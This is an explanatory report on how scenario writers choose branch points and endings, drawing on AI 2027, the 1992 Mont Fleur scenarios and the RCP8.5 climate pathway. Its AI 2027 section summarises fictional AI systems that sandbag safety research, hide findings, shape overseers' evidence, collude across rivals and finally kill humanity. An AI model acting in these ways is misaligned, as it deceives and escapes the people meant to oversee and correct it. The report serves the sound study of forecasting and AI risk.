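# Choosing branch points and multiple endings in AI scenario narratives

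## What a branch point is and what an ending can show

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single dated story about the development of artificial intelligence up to a committee's vote on whether to slow down, then continues it twice, once for each way the vote could go. Such texts are called scenarios. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) reviewed the methods that professional futurists use and found more than two dozen definitions of the term. It settled on a product that describes a possible future state, how that state might come about, or both. Below, "scenario" always means a story with dates, actors and causes. Researchers, think tanks and at least one government have written such stories about AI, often with policymakers in mind, and many of the stories branch.

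A branch point is the moment after which a scenario continues in two or more different ways. An ending is one complete continuation, from the branch point to the close of the story. *AI 2027* has one branch point and two endings, called "race" and "slowdown". Branch points and endings are features of a text. History could have gone differently at countless moments, but a moment becomes a branch point only when a writer chooses to write up the alternatives. Kokotajlo and colleagues explored many other branches while drafting and published two.

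The default path is the continuation the authors expect if nobody intervenes. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was referring to such a path in July 2026 when he told Axios' *First look* (2026), "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo." He was arguing for a deal that would spread the approach to superintelligence (an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) over about a decade instead of a single year.

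### Decision, chance and assumption

A decision branch is a split caused by a named actor's choice. In *AI 2027*, for example, a committee has evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned, meaning that the system's goals differ from those its developers intended, and it must either slow down or carry on. The idea is much older than AI scenarios. Hudson Institute's *The use of scenarios*, written decades before 2000, recommends scenarios as a way for an analyst to get a feeling for "branching points dependent upon critical choices".

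In a chance branch, the split comes from an event or fact that no actor in the story chooses. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a 2025 set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, has a good example. In two of its stories, a developer decides to carry out a very large training run in 2027, but nobody decides the result. In A Bright Winter, the run yields too little to justify building anything bigger, while in Decentralised Mayhem it does more to automate AI research.

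An assumption branch comes from premises set before the story starts. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress in AI capabilities will have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The scenarios differ from the start, rather than splitting at a particular date or over a character's decision.

One project can use several kinds of branch point. The Centre for Future Generations starts with two premises: whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities, and whether one actor or many control development. It builds five core scenarios on these premises, then divides each into two paths, for ten endings.

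Whether a branch point is a decision or a chance event also depends on who is reading. Bishop and colleagues describe probability trees, whose branches are things that could happen, and decision trees, which have the same shape but whose branches are things that we will decide. A member of the committee can treat the vote as a decision, but for a journalist or a foreign government it is an uncertain event to which they might assign a probability.

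### Why authors branch, and what it costs

The simplest reason to write two endings is to show that a choice matters. If the story is the same up to a vote and very different after it, the vote looks like the cause. Kokotajlo and colleagues started their second ending from roughly the same premises as the first, as this comparison requires. The comparison is weaker if the writers also change something else between the endings, such as how hard a technical problem turns out to be.

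They wrote the race ending first, as their best guess, and then added the slowdown ending, partly because they wanted to depict "a more hopeful way things could end".

Other authors branch because they do not know what will happen. For Bishop and colleagues, this is close to the main reason for writing scenarios, since people who prepare only for the future they expect will be unprepared for the others. Having several stories also makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the forecast. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, analysed the existing definitions and found that scenarios come in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another. Applied strictly, that would exclude a story with a single timeline, such as Kokotajlo's own *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), but hardly anyone applies it that strictly.

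Branching protects against this misreading only at the branch point. Both endings of *AI 2027* share an opening in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note, "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they did not know when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) would arrive. The second ending could not have prevented a misunderstanding about timing, because it had the same timetable as the first.

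Branching takes work, and the amount rises quickly. If every continuation splits in two again, three rounds give eight endings and nine rounds give 512. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about premises. Five dimensions of uncertainty with three values each yield 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations, each of which could be developed into a scenario. The Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 candidate parameters to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. Its team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. Construction, outside review and rewriting took eight months, with a group of 20 experts, and the team still left out most day-to-day disruption and most detail about particular sectors.

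The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has instead put a lot of work into each scenario. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The group wrote the story through to an ending, scrapped it and wrote it again. It then wrote several versions of the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that this ending was the harder of the two because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. *AI 2040*, a later scenario about a plan the group recommends, took most of the team's time for a year.

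With a fixed budget, more endings mean fewer worked-out steps in each, and those steps are much of what a story adds to a table of possibilities. As the Hudson Institute text argues, a scenario forces the analyst to deal with details and dynamics that are easy to avoid in the abstract, and even a few arbitrarily chosen cases can be worth the effort. A two-paragraph ending still lets the analyst avoid most of those details.

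Scenario writers can reduce the work of branching. The Centre for Future Generations reused the same opening text for related scenarios until a distinctive event separated them. Late branch points then need little new writing, but everything before them stays the same across scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which left some of the branching to their readers.

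### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and normative scenarios

Two endings that look alike can make different claims. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user needs answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. A forecast answers the first question. The race ending of *AI 2027* is close to a forecast, since it follows the course its writers thought most plausible and their stated goal was predictive accuracy.

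A forecast written as a story has to pick a single value for each variable. For the arrival of artificial general intelligence, Kokotajlo and colleagues picked 2027, which was roughly their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians at publication were somewhat later, so they thought it more likely than not that it would arrive after 2027. This is not a contradiction, but a reader who sees only the story can't tell that their medians were later.

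A conditional forecast is a claim about what would happen if someone made a given choice, not a claim that anyone will make it. Someone who is sure that the committee will race can still accept the forecast "If the committee slows down, its company will lose its lead." A default path is also conditional, because it depends on nobody intervening. An author who expects governments to intervene will therefore forecast something different from his own default path.

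A normative scenario shows what should happen. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Both dates are conditional forecasts, and the recommendation depends on them. A reader may accept both dates but reject the plan, perhaps because they think a decade's delay would give up too much. Another may like the plan but doubt that it would delay superintelligence by ten years.

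Writing a normative scenario can also test the policy in it. If people who favour a policy try and fail to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, that is some evidence against the policy. Kokotajlo, who discussed *AI 2040* on a Lawfare podcast, calls this scenario scrutiny.

Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping the prediction will fulfil itself. They deny doing so and say they hope what they depict does not happen.

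### The probability of an ending

Bishop and colleagues give the rule for a probability tree: the probability of arriving at a final state is the product of the probabilities of the branches on the way to it, and the probabilities of all the final states add up to 100 per cent. For a story with one decision branch this becomes

P(ending) = P(reaching the branch) × P(the choice) × P(the outcome given the choice)

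where the probability of the choice assumes that the story has reached the branch. Authors seldom supply all three numbers. The Centre for Future Generations considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose events have a 0.3 chance of reaching a vote like the one in *AI 2027* and that, if they do, the committee has a 0.4 chance of slowing down and a 0.6 chance of racing. Suppose also that the chance of things turning out well is 0.5 after slowing and 0.1 after racing.

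| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down, good outcome | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.060 |
| Slow down, bad outcome | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.060 |
| Race, good outcome | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Race, bad outcome | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.162 |
| The vote never takes place | 1 − 0.3 | 0.700 |

At the branch, the probability of a good outcome is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. From the start of the story, it is 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.078, counting only good outcomes reached through the vote. The 0.7 in the bottom row also includes good and bad outcomes, which the story doesn't cover.

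The claim that slowing is better than racing compares a 0.5 chance of a good outcome with a 0.1 chance. It doesn't depend on the 0.3 chance of reaching the branch or the 0.4 chance of slowing, so it is consistent with slowing being the less likely choice and with the most probable ending, by a wide margin, being a bad one after racing. Those other two probabilities matter when judging how much the vote is worth influencing. A campaign that raised the chance of slowing from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the chance of a good outcome from 0.26 to 0.34 at the branch, but only from 0.078 to 0.102 overall.

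The factors can also change separately. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan in *AI 2040*. A change in that estimate, the middle factor, does not by itself show how well the plan would work if they adopted it.

A story shows only one outcome for each choice, so it cannot show that the chance of a good ending is 0.5 after slowing and 0.1 after racing. Suppose a scenario includes the first and fourth rows of the table, a good ending after slowing and a bad one after racing. Each outcome then looks certain. But the same two endings would also be possible if the chances were 0.9 after slowing and 0.8 after racing, where the choice hardly matters, or 0.1 and 0.5, where slowing is the mistake. Because a happy ending is not itself evidence for slowing, any support has to come from the reasons the story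 gives for thinking that one choice tends to lead to one result. A reader can examine those reasons and find some of them weak.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending by asking what was most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely lead from the same branch point to humans remaining in control. In the table, this means looking for the most likely story within the first row. They wrote no ending for the second row, in which the committee slows down and things go badly anyway, although it has the same probability in the example.

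The 0.5 itself has a subtler problem. Committees may be more likely to slow down when the evidence of danger is overwhelming, and such evidence may also make the danger easier to fix. Futures with a slowdown would then go well partly because of the evidence rather than the vote. A committee with weak evidence should therefore not expect the same odds from slowing down, and it needs a conditional forecast for its own situation.

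The probabilities also depend on what counts as a good outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought of their slowdown ending as the hopeful one. In a video introducing *AI 2040*, Rodriguez and Cox sum up the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Anyone who regards that concentration of power as a failure will put less than 0.5 on a good outcome after slowing, even if they expect the same events.

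Finally, each row of the table stands for a whole class of futures, and a written ending is only one member of its class. It specifies details such as a vote count, the months in which events happen and a treaty, and each added detail makes the ending less probable. Events are therefore very unlikely to follow any published ending closely, even if its general type is likely.

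## Earlier cases from South African politics and climate science

People have long read more into scenarios than their writers claimed. In South Africa in 1992, a team published four endings as possibilities, but most people would want only one of them. Climate researchers built a pathway with very high emissions that many people came to call "business as usual", which made it look like the default.

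### Three questions and four endings at Mont Fleur

In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk announced that he would release Nelson Mandela, legalise the African National Congress (ANC) and other opposition parties, and begin talks on a political transition. Until South Africa held its first all-race elections in April 1994, nobody knew whether the talks would succeed. In mid-1991 Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise yet another conference on the country's economic future. He and Vincent Maphai, a political scientist at the same university, assembled a team to write scenarios instead.

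The main record of their work is Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), which reprints the team's newspaper supplement with a later introduction by Adam Kahane, who worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell and facilitated the workshops. The 22 team members included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, two of the ANC's leading economists, and Mosebyane Malatsi of the more radical Pan Africanist Congress (PAC). Johann Liebenberg, a Chamber of Mines executive, served alongside Howard Gabriels, a former mineworkers' union official who had opposed him in violent strikes. The Inkatha Freedom Party had nobody on the team, which Kahane regretted. Kahane recalls in his book on the method that the project was first called "An Alternative Scenario Planning Exercise of the Left", because le Roux and Maphai wanted an opposition answer to scenarios from big business.

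The team met for three workshops between September 1991 and March 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch. Members could propose any story they thought could happen, whether or not they wanted it to. They came up with 30, including revolutions, right-wing revolts and free-market utopias, then narrowed these to nine and finally four, judging them mainly on plausibility and consistency. Malatsi told a story in which the Chinese army helped the liberation movements defeat the government, but dropped it as soon as he had told it because he could see that it would not happen.

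Three yes-or-no questions separate the four surviving stories. They come in a fixed order, and the first "no" decides the ending.

*Is a settlement negotiated?* If not, the result is Ostrich. Foreign governments become more tolerant of white South Africa, so de Klerk's government hardens its position and the talks collapse. The government forms a "moderate alliance" that the liberation movements reject. Resistance and repression follow, and capital and skilled people leave. The team thought the parties would probably resume negotiations eventually, which would return them to the same branch point with worse problems than before.

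*Is the transition rapid and decisive?* If there is a settlement but the answer here is no, the result is the Lame Duck scenario. A coalition of all the main parties governs for most of the decade, under minority vetoes and under sunset clauses that slowly phase out parts of the old system. It can agree only on weak policies. Even if it governs well, investors hold back because they don't know what sort of government will replace it, and the clauses that should reassure them prolong that uncertainty.

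*Are the government's policies sustainable?* If a democratic government takes power quickly but the answer is no, it follows the path of Icarus, who flew too close to the sun. It spends heavily to make up for apartheid, subsidises food and controls prices. Growth is spectacular for a year or two. Then the budget deficit rises well above 10 per cent, inflation rises sharply and the economy collapses. The people the government meant to help end up worse off than before, probably under authoritarian rule.

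Three "yes" answers lead to Flight of the Flamingos, named for birds that take off slowly, fly high and fly together. Growth starts slower than in Icarus but averages close to five per cent a year over the decade. The incomes of poorer people rise by six to nine per cent a year, and those of the richest groups by one to three.

Kahane describes the three forks as decisions that political leaders would have to make in the months ahead. That makes them decision branches in this report's terms, though no single actor controls any of them. A settlement, for example, needs at least two sides to agree. The third fork is also partly a chance branch, because whether a spending policy is sustainable depends partly on how the economy responds to it.

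### Whether Flight of the Flamingos was a recommendation

The team wrote that its scenarios were possible futures rather than blueprints, and that its members disagreed substantially about the details of the good one, Flight of the Flamingos. Some expected it to prepare the way for a more radical left-wing programme, while others expected a freer market or thought South Africans might be content to stay where they were.

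But the same supplement opens with findings that are hard to read as neutral. The team calls a decisive democratic settlement "imperative" and warns that muddling through is dangerous. It also lists conditions for any successful programme, including a bill of rights, proportional representation, a market-oriented economy, and fiscal and monetary discipline. Although the members had not agreed on a programme, the conditions they had agreed on ruled out much of what their own parties wanted.

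Kahane was later more direct in *Learning from Experience* (2010), where he calls Flight of the Flamingos a "bright vision of a future to work towards" and the other three stories "dark prophecies of futures to avoid". In *Transformative Scenario Planning* (2018), an abridgement of part of his book published in Ethik und Militär, he maintains that a team using his method writes about what could happen rather than what should. Yet he also credits the Mont Fleur team with putting a "proposal" about economic strategy on the national agenda. Both descriptions can be true, since the members may have argued only about plausibility in the workshops and still produced a set of scenarios with an obvious favourite.

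He explains how that could happen in his introduction to the reprint. The members agreed that armed revolution, continued minority rule, tightly limited majority rule and socialism could not work in the circumstances, and a feasible and desirable outcome emerged by elimination. But if the team missed a workable option, or rejected one after telling only its worst version, the remaining story may not be the best one available.

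When le Roux and Malatsi took their scenarios to the PAC's national executive, a committee member asked why none of the scenarios described a successful revolution. Malatsi answered that he had tried but could not tell a convincing story of one in the next ten years. According to le Roux, nobody on the committee could either, and he thought this was crucial to the party's later change of position. The exchange is an early case of scenario scrutiny in which a policy failed because nobody could tell a convincing story of its success.

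Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, gives a reason why national scenarios tend to become advice. A company's scenarios usually describe conditions it cannot control, and the company works out separately how to respond. But political leaders and voters can bring a national scenario about, so it is also an option open to its readers. The University of the Western Cape's announcement of the launch, *Future options for SA to go public* (1992), already used the word "options". Galer finds the same mixture of description and advice in the High Road and Low Road scenarios, which the mining company Anglo American had been presenting since 1986, and describes High Road as normative.

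In David Schmidt's satirical column *Mont Fleur revisited* (1992), a fictional academic complains that all the major South African scenario sets share the plot of a medieval morality play, with heaven at one end, hell at the other and various purgatories in between. The academic then reduces Mont Fleur to instructions that the National Party must let the ANC take over quickly and that the ANC must then behave itself. Schmidt, a regional director of the democracy institute Idasa, was joking, but the summary is fair, because some party's mistake causes each bad ending.

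The tree is less helpful on the questions South Africans were arguing about. In 1992 they disagreed about how much the state could spend, and few people would have called the policies they favoured unsustainable. A reader who accepted every warning in the set would still not have known which budget to vote for. The team admitted that the boundaries between its endings were blurred. Some sunset clauses were necessary to get a settlement, but too many would produce Lame Duck, and it was unclear how large a deficit the country could run before it crashed.

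### What Mont Fleur changed

According to Kahane, the Icarus scenario had the most influence. Manuel and Mboweni presented the scenarios to Mandela and other ANC leaders, many of whom expected to pay for redistribution out of the country's existing wealth. When some objected, Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party, cited the failure of socialist programmes in the Soviet Union and told them to take Icarus seriously. The ANC government that took office in 1994 was strict about its finances. When Mboweni became governor of the Reserve Bank in 1999, he assured an audience of bankers, "We are not Icarus". De Klerk had earlier responded to the scenarios by protesting that he was not an ostrich.

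These remarks show that powerful people remembered the scenarios' names and used them, but they are weaker evidence that the scenarios changed policy. Manuel, who became finance minister, said in 2000 that there was no straight line from Mont Fleur to the government's economic policy, though a fair amount of the policy went back there. Malatsi attributed many of the PAC's changes, including giving up its arms and joining the elections, "directly or indirectly" to the project. Both men had helped to write the scenarios. The United Nations Development Programme commissioned a history of the exercise that called it a spectacular success, but Galer notes that the history also relied mainly on interviews with participants.

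Mont Fleur was not the only influence. Derek Keys, de Klerk's finance minister, briefed Manuel on the state of the economy, and Manuel repeated the briefing to Mandela, who later recalled being frightened by it. Kahane counts this as part of Mont Fleur's influence, since Keys offered the briefing at one of the team's workshops. But Keys was describing the economy as it was, and Mandela might have been just as frightened if nobody had written the Icarus scenario. Kahane also allows that fiscal caution fitted the global economic consensus of the time and that Manuel and Mboweni held office for many years. Testing his claim that Mont Fleur helped to avert an economic disaster would require a comparison with a South Africa that never held the workshops, which nobody can observe.

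Critics on the left tend to accept that the scenarios mattered and to regret it. Galer quotes the economist Terreblanche, who saw scenario work of this period as part of a business effort to keep its power and privilege under democracy, and Galer concedes that there is some truth in the charge. Africa Is a Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) names Mont Fleur as the best-known of the exercises that steered the ANC towards orthodox economics, and argues that a planner's ideology determines what goes into a scenario and so what comes out. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the project's left-wing origins and the economists on its team. But, as the critics would expect, none of the four stories shows a government that spends heavily on the poor from the start and succeeds. Icarus is a warning about enormous deficits, and a government could have avoided those while spending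 a good deal more than a fiscally strict one would.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The trouble with RCP8.5 came from a label. A representative concentration pathway (RCP) is a course of greenhouse gas concentrations through this century, used in climate models. The number in the name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers prepared RCP8.5 and several milder pathways for the 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The differences between the pathways most resemble assumption branches.

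Accounts differ on what RCP8.5 was for. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) describes it as a high-emissions scenario that scientists and the press widely presented as business as usual. According to Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, it was meant from the start to show policymakers a business-as-usual world, with little or no effort to limit emissions. The two accounts can be reconciled, because RCP8.5 is one of many possible scenarios without new climate policy, which vary in population, economic growth and coal use. Its modellers chose one near the top of the range, and in the title of their 2011 description they called its emissions "comparatively high".

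The label lost that qualification. "Business as usual" can mean a future conditional on governments adopting no new climate policies, or a forecast of the future we are heading for. Having only a few pathways probably encouraged the confusion. A researcher who wanted to compare strong climate policy with none would naturally take the lowest and highest pathways, and would need a name for the highest.

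In a *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. For example, a policy that would hold warming to 2°C prevents three degrees of warming against a baseline of 5°C, but only one against a baseline of 3°C. An exaggerated baseline also makes the task look harder, and Scientific American reported the worry that unreasonable scenarios could make goals such as those of the Paris Agreement seem less achievable than they are.

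The climate scientist Michael Mann objected on the day the comment appeared. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, linked it to an earlier article in which Hausfather had argued that burning fossil fuels as usual would probably bring only about 3°C of warming. Mann contrasted this with the 3 to 5°C typically cited from IPCC projections. So the disagreement was partly about how bad the default path is, and changing the label would not settle that. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but found the change "not very substantive" compared with the bigger questions.

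Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year by arguing that total carbon dioxide emissions so far had followed it closely. A reply in the same journal pointed out that, by the same method, two newer and lower pathways matched near-term emissions much better than the updated version of RCP8.5 did. In any case, a good match over the first fifteen years is weak evidence of which pathway the world will follow to 2100, because pathways that end far apart start from the same point and stay close together for years.

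A high-emissions case can still be useful. An engineer planning a sea wall may want to know what happens at the top of the range, even if it is unlikely. The scenarios for CMIP7, the next international round of climate modelling, include such a case but with lower emissions than before. Their designers judged that emissions as high as those in the successor to RCP8.5 were no longer plausible, given cheaper renewable energy, existing climate policies and recent emissions. They call the new case "High", which describes its place in the set without implying that the world is heading there.

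### The 2001 dispute over probabilities

Giving each climate scenario a probability might have prevented the confusion, and climate researchers had argued in *Nature* almost twenty years earlier about whether to do so. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century emissions, which modelling teams produced using six computer models. The IPCC gave them no probabilities and stated that none was the most likely or the best guess.

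Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in May 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely severe warming is to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and that they would guess if experts did not tell them. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises this side of the debate as the view that decision-makers will assign probabilities anyway, without the techniques experts can use to control well-known biases in such judgments.

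Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess which is most likely. Their objection was strongest for social choices. More data can narrow estimates of a physical fact, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. But emissions in 2080 depend on future laws and inventions, and a precise probability for them can suggest knowledge that experts don't have. The IPCC report uses the term "deep uncertainty" to make the general point that when experts dispute the model itself, the probabilities they supply may misrepresent how much they know.

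Events supported Schneider on one point almost at once. Also in July 2001, climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming assumed that 35 of the emissions scenarios were equally likely. The scenario writers had declined to rank them, but equal weighting was not a neutral way to respect that decision, because it made the result depend on how many scenarios of each kind they happened to write.

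The Mont Fleur tree gives no probabilities either, so readers can weight its endings very differently. To take three invented examples, one reader might give the four endings equal weight, another might give even odds to each of the three questions, and a third, more optimistic reader might put the chance of a "yes" at 0.7 every time.

| Ending | Equal weight for each ending | Even odds at each question | 0.7 chance of "yes" at each question |
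|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Lame Duck | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| Icarus | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.147 |
| Flight of the Flamingos | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.343 |

The first two readers both think they are assuming nothing, yet one gives the good ending twice the probability that the other does. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Even the optimist, who expects the right answer at every fork, thinks the country will probably not reach Flight of the Flamingos, because that requires the right answer at all three forks.

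Published probabilities would have helped an outsider such as a foreign investor. But if the team had announced a 50 per cent chance of Ostrich, it would have been telling de Klerk the odds of his own decision, and he might have changed that decision as a result. This is the best argument for Grubler and Nakicenovic's position, and it applies to any decision branch where the decision-maker is among the readers. It is much weaker for a chance branch, since telling people the probability of a drought does not change whether one occurs.

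Scenario writers can partly solve this problem by giving probabilities only for what follows from each choice. A climate modeller can estimate the range of warming for a given course of emissions without estimating how likely governments are to follow it, and the Mont Fleur team could have said how probable a crash was at a given level of spending. These conditional forecasts are what a government choosing a policy needs most. But the engineer deciding how high to build the sea wall does not control the world's emissions, and so also needs an estimate of how likely each course is.

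## AI 2027: a committee votes on slowing down

*AI 2027* has a simpler tree than Mont Fleur, with only one fork, which a committee decides. The committee votes in October 2027, more than two years into a story that runs from mid-2025 to around 2030. Its members disagree about whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers.

### The run-up

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its AI systems to help build the next one. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. Its human researchers can barely follow the work, and Agent-3, the older system that supervises Agent-4, also has trouble following it.

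Then Agent-3 finds two worrying signs. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when noise disrupts its processing, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Probes, which look for patterns in a system's internal activity, also suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Either sign could be a false alarm. OpenBrain's researchers have built deliberately misaligned systems and found that their methods would not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. That makes Agent-4's good test results less reassuring, but it doesn't show that Agent-4 is misaligned.

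The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, who manage OpenBrain jointly.

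The committee votes only because Agent-4 was caught. In *Footnotes*, the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, and they are unsure how hard a leading company would look. So even in a world that contains an Agent-4, the chance of reaching this branch point could be well below one.

### The choice in October 2027

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. They see a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. To slow down and stay ahead, the government would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably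 with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme and unlikely.

Two members could agree about the evidence and still vote differently, because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose one member thinks there is a one in five chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and that a misaligned Agent-4 would take over if OpenBrain kept using it but not if OpenBrain slowed down. She should vote to slow down unless losing the lead would be more than a fifth as bad as a takeover. A colleague who shares her estimates but thinks Chinese control of the most powerful AI would be nearly as bad as a takeover will vote to carry on. But he is assuming that China would control its own AI. If DeepCent is taking the same risks, losing the race might mean a takeover by a different system. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's system does turn out to be misaligned.

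The committee also hears a third proposal. OpenBrain's CEO, pretending to be neutral, suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. This compromise has no ending of its own because it is roughly what happens in the race ending, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues have the committee vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 and OpenBrain announce extra safety measures. The choice labeled "race" may therefore have seemed cautious to some members.

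The slowdown ending also opens with a 6–4 vote, this time to slow down and reassess. If two members change their minds, the story moves from one ending to the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues say public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment led to the vote to slow down, but both are just as strong before the vote to continue, since only the vote differs at the branch point.

Readers know more than the committee does, because the narrator tells them before the evidence turns up that Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor serve Agent-4's goals. So they watch to see whether the committee gets the right answer, and the members who vote to continue look more foolish to them than they would have to someone in the room.

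### The race ending

OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. By November OpenBrain is using Agent-5, which is so good at corporate politics that it controls what evidence reaches the committee. The committee is delighted with Agent-5's work and gives it more autonomy.

Another chance to stop comes in the same month. DeepCent is now three months behind, and Chinese researchers have frightened China's leader with their own case that AI is misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public supports talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. The disaster therefore depends on both the committee's vote and the President's refusal. A treaty might still have averted it, since the narrator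 describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of keeping control.

During 2028 Agent-5 helps run the economy and the government. People lose their jobs but receive generous support. America and China build up their armed forces on the advice of their AIs. In 2029 they make peace and agree to replace those AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. The peace is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. By mid-2030 humans are in the way of its expanding factories, and it kills them. The story ends with its machines spreading through space.

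### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its team of alignment experts five times as large. They question isolated earlier versions of Agent-4 about its research and catch them contradicting one another. They discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and has hidden the results. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

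Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers would notice if it plotted anything substantial. It is also weaker, making AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the lead, the President invokes the Defense Production Act in November, a law that gives him powers over private industry. He effectively shuts down the projects of five rival American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but DeepCent has caught up by December. Diplomats consider a mutual slowdown, but it does not happen.

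In January 2028 the researchers produce Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. They build it by trying many training methods and reading each resulting system's thoughts to see what went wrong. Safer-2 performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October. By February its successor, Safer-3, has put OpenBrain ahead again, and the President asks it for advice. Safer-3 offers three strategies: do nothing, race hard enough to overwhelm China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. The President chooses the "We win, they lose" option of racing.

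Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4. Researchers disagree about whether it is aligned, partly because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but DeepCent's system is misaligned, and in July it secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs negotiate a treaty that both governments accept. The deal includes new chips that can run only AIs bound to enforce the treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole bargain, while the Chinese leaders hear a cover story.

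In the more hopeful ending, the Vice President wins that November's election, and poverty and many diseases disappear over the following years. In 2030 the AIs help Chinese protesters overthrow their government, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls. The story stops at a second decision branch, where the Oversight Committee, which controls the AIs, could either give up its power or keep it. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not write out either outcome as a story, but they find both plausible and list reasons for each. For example, members who favour democracy might alert Congress, while others might cling to power for fear of what an investigation would reveal about their past.

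### What follows from the vote

A good deal of the slowdown ending depends on things that the committee does not decide in October.

| Event in the slowdown ending | What the vote contributes | What else the event needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, October 2027 | Time to investigate | Isolated copies that fail to agree on a story |
| US projects merge, November 2027 | A threatened lead, which gives the President a reason to act | The President's order and cooperative rivals |
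| Nobody seizes the AIs for themselves | Readable reasoning, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide | Restraint, or mutual distrust, among the powerful |
| Safer-2 is aligned, January 2028 | Willingness to use a weaker but readable system | A solution that takes about three months to find |
| The President chooses to race, February 2028 | Nothing direct | His own decision, and a China that does not go to war |
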